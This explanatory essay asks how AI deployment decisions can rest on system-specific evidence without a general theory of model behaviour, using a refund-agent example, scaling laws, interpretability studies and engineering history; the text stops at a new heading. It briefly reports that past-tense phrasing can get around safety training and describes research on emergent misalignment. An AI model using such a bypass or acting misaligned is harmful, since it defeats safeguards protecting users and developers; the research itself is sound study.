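# Justifying AI deployment decisions on system-specific evidence without a general theory of model behaviour

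## What is being decided when an AI system is deployed, and on what evidence?

A deployment decision is the choice to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a particular AI system for a particular use. Companies that build AI models make such decisions when they put a product on sale, and so does a hospital that lets its doctors consult a chatbot or a shop that uses one to handle customer emails. There is no general way to predict what a machine learning system will do, so the people who decide have to rely mostly on system-specific evidence, meaning observations of that system or closely related ones.

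### Training in place of specification

In conventional software, a programmer spells out what the program should do. If a refund program must never pay back more than the customer paid, some line in it compares the two amounts, and a reviewer can find and read it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build modern AI models using deep learning. They feed a network of simple processing units a vast number of examples, billions or trillions for the largest models. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, so that the network does a little better. Developers typically first train a language model to predict the next word in a text, then refine it in a second stage, post-training,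 for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest.

No one has to write a rule about refunds. Engineers understand the code that runs the model, but it describes only the arithmetic, and the same code would run a model that follows a refund policy and a model that ignores it. The two models differ in their weights. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and it spreads information across so many units that, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Techniques for examining a model's internals need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

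Knowing what the developers trained the model to do is of limited help in predicting its behaviour. Training a model to predict the next word only partly serves the developers' aim of accurate, useful help, and the corrections they add afterwards may not cover every input. In an example from the same survey, putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training, a weakness that reading code would probably not have revealed.

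### The model and the system

A deployment decision concerns a system, which here means a model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, users and setting. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other software. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product built around it. The guide also describes how the effects of one weakness depend on the product. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot with the same tendency may make up a refund policy. If the chatbot can also act, it may pay the wrong refund or claim to have done something it has not done.

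An invented example with invented figures will make this more exact. An online retailer is considering a customer-support agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as write replies. The agent reads a customer's message (a "ticket"), looks up the order and the refund policy, and answers. It can issue refunds up to a fixed limit and passes tickets above that limit to an employee. It will handle one million tickets a year. The retailer is concerned about wrong refunds, meaning the agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow or pays the wrong amount.

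Could the retailer simply buy a model with excellent test scores? Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that this would not settle the matter. They imagine two medical assistants built on an identical model. The first passes the user's question straight to the model and returns the answer. The second must first ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies. Faced with a question about a drug interaction, the first assistant answers at once and the second holds back until it has the missing facts. In their notation

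$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $B$ is behaviour in use, $M$ the model's weights, $S$ the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools, user interface) and $C$ the context, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. A test of $M$ alone cannot tell the two assistants apart, because $M$ is the same in both.

It is also unsafe to assume that scaffolding tested on one model will have the same effect on another. In an experiment with three models and four kinds of scaffolding, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged. The study is small, with 180 transcripts, but one clear interaction of this kind is enough to cast doubt on the practice of testing models and scaffolding separately and adding up the results.

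The distinction between a model and a system also matters commercially. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users; organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply. A company spokesperson said of an earlier pair with the same names that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow" (Semafor, *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*). The two products are therefore separate systems, each with its own deployment decision. Evidence that Fable's safeguards withstand attack supports releasing Fable but not Mythos.

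For this reason, *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) asks evaluators to report the tools, memory, prompts, permissions and software versions along with the model's name. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing the whole assembly, but acknowledges that using tools makes it harder to tell what a result means about the model's own abilities. This matters a good deal to researchers comparing models, but the retailer can accept it because a correct refund is equally useful whether the model or the order database was responsible.

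### Operating conditions and failure rate

Even a fully described system has no single level of safety apart from its use. Its operating conditions are the range and frequency of the inputs, users and circumstances it meets. Its failure rate is the share of uses in which it does a specified harmful or wrong thing. The second depends on the first. If a share $w_i$ of tickets is of kind $i$, and the agent fails on a share $p_i$ of that kind, its overall failure rate is

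$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i .$$

Suppose that 98% of the retailer's tickets are routine and 2% are disputes, and that the agent pays a wrong refund on 1 in 10,000 routine tickets and 1 in 100 disputes. The overall rate is then $p = 0.98 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.000298$, or about 300 wrong refunds in a year of one million tickets. If disputes grow to 10% of the tickets, say because a courier has gone bankrupt, the rate rises to $0.00109$, or about 1,090 wrong refunds a year, even though the agent hasn't changed.

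The operating conditions also include the users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, although safety in use depends on who uses the system and why. Two retailers using the same agent will have different values of $p$ if only one of them has practised refund fraudsters among its customers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rule, how the testers try to provoke the failure and how they sample, even if the model is unchanged. A grader who counts a refund that is one cent off as wrong will report a higher rate than one who accepts it. "The agent is 99.9% reliable" therefore means little until someone specifies the kind of failure, the scoring rule and the mix of tickets. A manager can then judge the consequences. At one million tickets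 a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 wrong refunds, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten.

### What there is to go on

The cheapest evidence usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark run shows directly which tasks the system completed with the settings used in that run. Deployers have to infer that the tasks measure the ability named in the benchmark's title. This inference can be wrong because many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, on which a model can find the right answer by a shortcut. Deployers also have to infer that the ability will carry over to real work, such as handling a customer's ticket.

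In red-teaming, experts try to make the system fail and adapt their attempts as they go. A reproducible failure shows that the system can fail in that way, but not how often it will do so with ordinary customers, because the experts deliberately chose difficult inputs. Finding no failures is harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked time, access or the right idea. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low.

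Trials with users test the system with people who phrase things badly, leave out details or misread the reply. This can make a large difference. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites work by Bean and colleagues in which language models reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. A trial does not show whether later users, who are more numerous and have not volunteered, will resemble the participants.

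Operating records are the logs, complaints and incident reports of a system already in use. They come closest to what the retailer wants to know, because the tickets in them are real. They can also reveal problems in systems that tested well. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. But records contain only what a person or system captured, and a customer who receives too much money may not complain. Operating records are also unavailable at the first release, because the system has not yet been used.

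Researchers can also inspect a model's internals by recording the network's activity on chosen inputs and looking for patterns that accompany a topic or a type of behaviour. They directly observe only numbers, so they must interpret what a pattern means and what role it plays on inputs they have not tried. The methods for this are still immature.

Finally, there is evidence from earlier versions and other close relatives of a system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied in part on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. The company had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions), and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and free of new worrying traits. Using observations of one model to assess another means inferring that the differences between them do not matter, but sometimes they do.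 Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models further trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

### The step to untested cases

All six kinds of evidence leave the same gap, which one can set out as a short argument.

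1. The evidence consists of observations of a limited number of cases, in tests or in past use.
2. Use will bring cases that nobody has observed, and whether deployment is a good idea depends on what the system does in those.
3. There is no general theory of model behaviour, meaning a body of laws that would predict from a model's design, data and training what it does in untested conditions.
4. So the observations do not entail the claim about use, and no known law connects the two.

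The argument's third premise rules out justifying the step by deduction from general laws, but leaves open whether it can be justified in another way.

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 test tickets, a thousandth of a year's work, and the agent handles every one correctly. The result could be described as showing that the agent follows the refund policy, or just that it does so when the customer writes clearly and the order record is complete. If all the test tickets were clear and all the records complete, both descriptions fit equally well, but only the first covers garbled messages. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes this point about benchmarks in general, and adds that more test items produced by the same narrow rule may not help to choose between such descriptions. Another 10,000 clear tickets would give the retailer no more evidence about how the agent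 handles garbled ones.

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring from tests how a system will perform in use. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent the inputs in use. And success must reflect a property that extends beyond the particular test items, rather than the system having learned to pass those items. Money can buy a large enough sample, and statistics can then bound the failure rate. The other two requirements call for knowledge about the tickets and the agent, which more passes alone do not provide.

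Knowing how a system works may not be enough to justify a claim about how it performs. Sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in fact) because the tools fetched real documents before answering. Reynolds recounts that Magesh and colleagues then measured the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Fetching documents may well have reduced hallucinations, but it did not eliminate them.

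Often more than one step needs to be justified. Reynolds distinguishes the responses on a benchmark, the outputs of a product built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of relying on that work. Evidence that supports each of two neighbouring steps may not support the two together. The retailer might know that the agent's draft decisions are usually right, and that supervisors catch most of the mistakes in junior staff's drafts. This would not show that supervisors catch most of the agent's mistakes, which may be of a different kind and more fluently written.

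The retailer cannot avoid the problem by waiting, because delay is also a deployment decision with consequences that somebody has to estimate. The employees who answer the tickets today also pay some wrong refunds, at a rate the retailer may never have measured.

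## How far does theory predict what a trained model will do?

That argument's third premise, that no general theory of model behaviour exists, needs checking because parts of a theory do exist and some work well. To replace testing in a deployment decision, a theory would have to predict a specific behaviour in a stated, untested condition, with a known margin of error. For example, it might predict that the retailer's refund agent will pay a wrong refund on 2 to 4 of every 10,000 tickets that mix two languages, before anyone has tested the agent on such tickets.

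Theories in physics routinely make predictions far beyond the cases they came from. For example, the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in its orbit. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives this example in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* and finds few theories of deep learning that extend so far.

### Scaling laws

The most successful predictions in deep learning concern the loss. For a language model, this measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it has not trained on:

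$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the training effort. In its simplest form

$$L(x) = a\,x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the amount of computing power, the amount of data or the number of weights, and researchers fit the constants $a$ and $\alpha$ to smaller training runs. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would multiply the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, whatever the starting point. Developers can use this to estimate the final loss of a very expensive model before they pay for it. However, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, acknowledge, no one can yet reliably derive $\alpha$ from the data and the design of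 the network. The law is a regularity that researchers have observed within families of similar models and cannot yet explain.

Even an accurate forecast of the loss can miss large changes in behaviour, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million decides whether a model refuses a forbidden refund, and the probability of the right token falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The model will now nearly always grant the refund, but its loss rises by only $(\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01)/10^6$, or about 0.0000046, which is too little to notice. Scaling laws also usually describe a model after the first stage of training, before the post-training, instructions and tools that largely determine how the agent treats a customer.

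The loss often fails to predict scores on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may solve some of these problems.

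The evidence is mixed on whether models with equal loss have equal abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that they tend to, even across different network designs, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. Even if the first result holds, it would be of little use to the retailer, which is choosing between models from companies that train on different data.

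The forecasts improve when researchers use a neural network instead of a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's later benchmark accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its mean absolute error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard scaling formula, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. But the forecast uses the record of the model being predicted, so it is closer to system-specific evidence than to deduction from a law. An error of two percentage points is also more than sixty times the refund agent's failure rate of 0.03%.

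### Generalisation bounds

Statistical learning theory offers something that looks more like a guarantee. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on the examples it learned from. In one of the simplest versions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on $n$ training examples, $R$ is the error rate on new ones, and $|F|$ is the number of different models that training could have produced. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by luck, and the term $\ln|F|$ allows for this.

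For a large network, the allowance is too large for the bound to be informative. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each give $\ln|F| \approx 7.8 \times 10^{10}$. With a million training examples, the bound guarantees only that the error rate on new examples is at most about 197 higher than on the training examples, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds are often "vacuous" in this way for language models.

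More recent bounds do better. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived bounds that become tighter as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion. This is partly because rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits harms a larger model less, which makes the larger model simpler than its number of weights suggests. However, the bounds apply to the loss from predicting the next token, which is a limited guide to behaviour.

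Even a tighter bound would assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. In the formula above, $R$ is the error rate under that assumption. If the share of disputes among the retailer's tickets rises, the bound no longer applies. Nguyen points out that there is no generally robust way to tell when an input lies outside the training distribution, so theory doesn't provide a reliable warning either.

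The formula is immediately useful in one case. If the retailer tests a finished agent on fresh tickets and does not adjust it afterwards, there is only one candidate, so $\ln|F| = 0$ and the bound can be quite tight. But this result follows from sampling alone and would hold just as well for a human clerk. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also uses no knowledge of neural networks. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response and extrapolates from the worst of them to far more queries than anyone could test. The method relies on test queries resembling later ones, and the paper expresses only a hope that past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk.

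### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious case that a real theory is coming. In April 2026, they proposed calling it "learning mechanics" and cited five bodies of work as evidence.

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove the nonlinear steps from a network, for instance, the equations show that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones too.
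2. Other results come from limits, much as physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. A network of infinite width either learns new internal representations or barely changes the ones it started with, depending on how theorists scale its initial weights.
3. Some measurements follow simple empirical laws. Scaling laws are one example. Another concerns the sharpness of the loss, roughly how steeply it curves around the current weights. In training on the full dataset with step size $\eta$, sharpness typically climbs to about $2/\eta$ and stays there.
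4. Theory can explain some of the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. Engineers can tune these on a small, cheap model and carry them over to a much wider one.
5. Certain phenomena recur in very different networks. Image generators with different designs, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Some of these predictions are very accurate, but they mostly concern the course of training, and they describe averages over many weights or examples. The retailer wants to know about a rare event in a finished system, and that event counts as a failure only because of a refund policy. Simon and colleagues accept that their mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, the study of a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology.

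Some sceptics say that decades of effort should have produced a theory by now. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are cheap and fast, and that other sciences also took decades. They tell those who want a theory of data instead that both are necessary. They largely agree with the objection that the networks theorists understand are primitive next to a large language model. They expect that extending theory to language models will take a long time, but hope that "local theories" of small parts of the process will be useful in the near term. They list safety among the reasons to want a theory, but they do not claim to have one that could support a decision to release a model.

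Critics of the paper say that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts experimenters had already found, and that even its best practical result, the rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones, could have come from experiment or a simple toy model. They also object to the title, because the programme does not investigate what procedures any particular network has learned. One might reply that a young science often begins by explaining known facts. That is a reason for patience with the research, but the retailer has to decide before the research is finished.

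### What researchers can learn from a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a particular network has learned, so its findings amount to a partial theory of that one network. Researchers look for internal features that represent something recognisable, and for circuits of connected features that carry out a step of a computation. They can show that a model's activity carries certain information, and can alter that activity to test whether the information affects the output.

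Theory can sometimes support a forecast. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that further training on examples of insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), why narrow training has such broad effects is still an open question. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict where the effects would be strongest. Before the harmful training, they recorded the original model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training example. They then trained the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness". Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation between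 distance and score of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

This is about as close as current work comes to predicting a specific behaviour in advance, and it still falls short. The correlation applies to averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, and the automated scores agreed only moderately with human ones. It can be used to rank prompts, but not to estimate the rate of harmful answers. Li and colleagues also found that knowledge of one model's internals may not carry over to a closely related model. They identified a pattern of activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that pattern from a copy of the same original model that had been trained on bad medical advice, the copy became more misaligned.

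A model may hold correct information that doesn't reach its output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) in its written answers. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using only the model's internal activity. Given one hazardous case and one harmless case, the probe would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The study's headline result is the difference between these two percentages, a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does.

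That number needs care because one percentage is the share of hazards that the model flagged, while the other measures how well the probe ranks pairs of cases. The first also depends on the scoring program. The original program searched the answers for set phrases and missed some sound advice that was worded differently. A better program raised the model's figure to 72.9% and shrank the gap to 25 points. The probe's score may also be inflated. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages, so a probe that could tell only invented messages from real ones would already score about 83%. The actual probe reached 96% at the first layer of the network, where the model has processed the text very little, so it may have been partly detecting vocabulary and style.

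Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and forced the 20 strongest to the levels typical of correct answers. This did not change whether any answer was correct. In a second model, built so that people can read and adjust its internal concepts, adjusting the hazard-related ones fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections, no better than adjusting concepts at random. The best method fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. With two small models and one task, the study cannot show that such methods fail in general, but it does show that researchers can find relevant information in a model without being able to predict or control what the model does with it.

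A mismatch can also appear in a model's visible reasoning. In a test on cancer cases, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that on 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. The retailer should therefore not treat evidence that the agent represents the refund policy correctly as evidence that it will obey the policy. A probe might still be useful for flagging doubtful cases for a person to review, as Basu and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to measure its error rate.

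### What theory can predict now

The table grades the predictions by how much they could help with a deployment decision.

| Quantity | What is possible now |
|---|---|
| Loss of a larger model in the same family | A close forecast from smaller training runs |
| Benchmark accuracy later in training | A forecast to within about two percentage points on average, from the model's own earlier results |
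| Score on a particular task, from the loss alone | A dependable trend for some tasks, which developers must check case by case |
| Prompts that a narrow harmful training set will affect most | A rough ranking, in the models that Li and colleagues studied |
| Failure rate on the same mix of cases as in the test | A statistical bound that needs no theory of the model |
| Failure rate on a kind of case that nobody has tested | No prediction with a known error |

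The retailer needs the kind of prediction in the last row for its garbled and bilingual tickets, so the third premise holds where it matters for the decision. Theory can still help with other decisions. A developer may use a scaling law to judge that a larger model is worth training, and may use a distance measure like Li and colleagues' to decide which prompts to test first. Whether the agent should be allowed to pay refunds depends on tests and monitoring, which in Nguyen's account of AI substitute for an understanding of the system rather than derive from it.

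## How have engineers and doctors justified using things they could not explain?

Engineers and doctors have often had to decide whether to use something before anyone could calculate how it would behave, and some of their methods worked very well. Whether those methods would work for the retailer depends on why they succeeded, since one that worked for propellers may rely on facts that don't hold for AI models.

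### The propeller tests

When the Wright brothers set out to build an aircraft, they found no theory that could predict how a propeller would perform (Embry-Riddle, *Aircraft Propellers*, textbook chapter). Between 1916 and 1926, the Stanford University engineers William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers in a wind tunnel. Aircraft engineers used their data for many years (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).

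Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, made these tests a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He had spent years doing wind-tunnel research himself. *Walter G. Vincenti* (Corn, 2026) describes how he rejected the common view that engineering is just applied science. Vincenti called the Stanford method parameter variation. Engineers repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing the quantities that define its shape or working conditions. They can then design from the measurements where theory is too weak for them to calculate the performance.

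Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the five variables in the first series. The most important was the pitch ratio. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved like a screw through wood, and the pitch ratio is that distance divided by the diameter. Durand and Lesley tested pitch ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The other four variables had two values each. The pitch was constant along the blade or varied, the blade was narrow or wide, its outline was nearly straight or curved, and its driving face was flat or cambered (hollowed). The laboratory made all $3 \times 2^4 = 48$ possible propellers by hand from sugar pine, each three feet across.

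Durand and Lesley then ran each propeller in a stream of air, usually moving at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, and changed its rotation speed in steps. At each step they recorded the thrust, the torque (the turning force on the shaft), the air speed, the rotation speed and the density of the air.

Durand plotted the results as curves. The horizontal axis was $V/(ND)$, where $V$ is the speed through the air, $N$ the number of turns per second and $D$ the diameter, so it shows how many diameters the propeller advances in one turn. The vertical axis showed the efficiency and two coefficients,

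$$C_T = \frac{T}{\rho V^2 D^2}, \qquad C_Q = \frac{Q}{\rho V^2 D^3}, \qquad \eta = \frac{TV}{2\pi N Q},$$

where $T$ is thrust, $Q$ torque, $\rho$ the density of the air and $\eta$ the efficiency.

Durand's own example shows how a designer would use the charts. Suppose the designer wants an eight-foot propeller with the shape of model No. 1, turning 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour (105.6 feet per second) at 3,000 feet. Then $V/(ND) = 105.6/(20 \times 8) = 0.66$. At 0.66 the curve for No. 1 gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685, in units of pounds and feet. The air at that height has a density of 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, so

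$$T = 0.00685 \times 0.071 \times 105.6^2 \times 8^2 \approx 347 \text{ pounds}.$$

In the same way, the torque curve shows that the propeller will need about 90 horsepower, and the efficiency comes to 74%. The designer has learned all this without building the propeller. For a pitch ratio of 0.8, which the first series did not include, the designer could interpolate between the curves for 0.7 and 0.9.

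Testing every combination also revealed exceptions. Straight blades generally needed more power than curved ones at the same $V/(ND)$, but propeller No. 18, which had straight blades, needed less than its curved counterpart, No. 20. Engineers who changed one feature at a time from a single starting design could easily have missed this exception.

### From the wind tunnel to the aircraft

The designer's calculation assumes that an eight-foot propeller in flight behaves like a three-foot model in a tunnel. Durand devoted a separate part of his report to this assumption. He listed some fifteen conditions that might affect a propeller, including the viscosity of the air and the finish of the blades. If the model has exactly the same shape as the full-size propeller, one length, the diameter, is enough to describe the difference in form. Dimensional analysis, which works out how quantities can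 combine from the units they carry, then gives a law of similitude:

$$T = \rho D^2 V^2 \, \varphi\!\left(\frac{V}{ND},\ \frac{\mu}{\rho D V},\ \frac{V}{U},\ \dots\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the viscosity of the air, $U$ is the speed of sound, and the remaining terms concern the bending of the blades. The function $\varphi$ is unknown, but an engineer can use the law without knowing it. If every quantity inside the brackets is the same for the model and the full-size propeller, $\varphi$ has the same value for both, so a measurement on one gives the thrust of the other.

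A small model cannot meet all these conditions at once. A three-foot model of a nine-foot propeller would need three times the air speed to match the viscosity term, but the same air speed to match the term for the speed of sound. Durand left out viscosity because he thought it would matter little in such turbulent air. He also judged from experiments that bending and air compression usually had little effect. That left only $V/(ND)$, the quantity on the horizontal axis of his charts. He didn't think that reasoning alone could justify these omissions, and he called for tests on full-size propellers.

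Lesley carried out such tests in the summer of 1924, with five propellers on a VE-7 biplane, while Durand tested models of the same five in front of a model of the aircraft. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, explain how hard it was to measure thrust in the air. The crew first measured the aircraft's drag by gliding with the propeller turning at a speed that produced almost no thrust. Lesley could then work out the thrust in powered flight from the drag, the aircraft's weight and the angle of climb or descent. An error of half a degree in that angle could change the calculated thrust by 17 pounds, in some cases 4% of the total. He estimated the engine's power from tests on the ground, but the engine lost about 3.5% of its power between the first of those tests and the last.

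The propellers' efficiency in flight was close to the model results, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10% higher than the models predicted, with an average difference of about 8%. Efficiency is the ratio of the useful power from the thrust to the power the propeller absorbs, so it stays the same when both rise by 8%. Durand and Lesley considered the difference too large and too consistent to be experimental error. Because it was consistent, a designer could correct for it by adding about 8% to the thrust and power from the model charts. But the correction came from one aircraft and five fairly similar propellers, with pitch ratios from 0.6 to 0.8, so the tests did not show whether it would hold for a very different aircraft.

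Several facts therefore supported applying the model results to aircraft. A few numbers could describe a blade. Performance changed smoothly with those numbers and with the operating speeds, so engineers could reasonably estimate values between the measured points. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* found a straight-line relation, over the range used in flight, between the speed of the blade tips and the speed of the air behind the propeller, both relative to flight speed. The law of similitude showed which differences between model and aircraft could matter, and the flights measured the combined effect of those that Durand had left out.

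Durand and Lesley did not have a full theory of propellers, but they used a good deal of theory, including dimensional analysis. They designed their varying-pitch blades using Stefan Drzewiecki's theory of propeller blades. These were generally slightly less efficient than the constant-pitch blades, although Durand noted that a different blade angle might have done better.

Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) describes a similar surprise his team had with aircraft wings in the 1940s. A new theory predicted that moving the thickest part of a triangular wing forward could greatly reduce its drag at supersonic speeds. The team tested one wing that was thickest halfway back and another that was thickest a fifth of the way back. The second wing had more drag than the first, contrary to the prediction.

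The theory had ignored friction, so the team tested whether friction was responsible by coating the wings with a mixture, mainly glycerin, that dries faster where the air flow is turbulent. The flow was smooth over about three quarters of the first wing but only about a quarter of the second, and turbulent flow produces more friction. The theory had been useful for predicting one part of the drag, but it predicted the total poorly.

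### Safety factors

Engineers also allow for what they do not know by making things stronger than they expect to need. The safety factor is

$$S = \frac{\text{load at which the part fails}}{\text{greatest load expected in use}}.$$

Aircraft structures commonly have to meet a safety factor of 1.5, so a part that should never carry more than 10 tonnes must be able to hold 15. The extra strength allows for weak material, a mistake in the calculations or an unusually violent gust, without engineers having to know which of these will occur.

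They do need to know what kind of load could break the part. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States allowed for the steady pressure of winds much stronger than the one that destroyed it in 1940, but that margin did not protect the bridge from twisting. The wind, at about 40 miles per hour, made the deck twist back and forth, and this movement drew more energy from the wind until the bridge broke up.

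A safety factor can also be meaningless if engineers have misunderstood what they are measuring. On space shuttle flights before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. A ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the accident commission, objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. The erosion showed that the joint was not working as they had expected, so no one could infer a margin of safety from it.

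In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) uses the *Challenger* accident to argue that, in general, error bars do not widen to account for a condition that analysts left out of a model. The essay is a weak authority, since Fauriat had a language model write the prose, but the point holds because error bars are calculated only from the possibilities that the analyst included.

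### Birds and jet engines

Before regulators approve a new type of jet engine, its maker has to show that it can withstand bird strikes. Engineers use a gas-powered cannon to fire dead birds into a running engine. After a single large bird goes in, the engine is allowed to stop working, but it must not catch fire or throw broken parts through its casing.

John Downer's *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) shows that bird-strike tests on jet engines depend on many disputed judgements, although they look like very direct evidence. Experts have to decide how heavy the birds should be, how many should arrive together, how fast they should travel and which part of the engine they should hit. They also disagree about whether a dead chicken is a good substitute for a wild bird in flight. A block of gelatine would make the test easier to repeat exactly, but it would be even less like a wild bird.

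The choice of test conditions can matter. In January 2009 an airliner leaving New York flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost thrust in both engines, and its pilots landed it on the Hudson River. Investigators found that the geese were heavier than the birds the engines had to withstand in certification tests.

Downer argues, most fully in *Rational Accidents* (2024), that tests alone cannot justify trust in airliners, because catastrophic failures are now so rare that no practical test programme could measure their frequency. In his account, the justification comes mainly from experience in service. Airlines have flown similar aircraft for many millions of hours, investigators have studied the failures, including crashes, and manufacturers have corrected the designs. Manufacturers also change their designs cautiously, so the record of an old engine remains good evidence about a similar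 new one.

This method depends on engineers being able to tell whether a change is small. The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s. Its new software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, which contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Earlier 737s did not have this software, so their decades of safe flights were not evidence that it was safe.

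### Treatments without explanations

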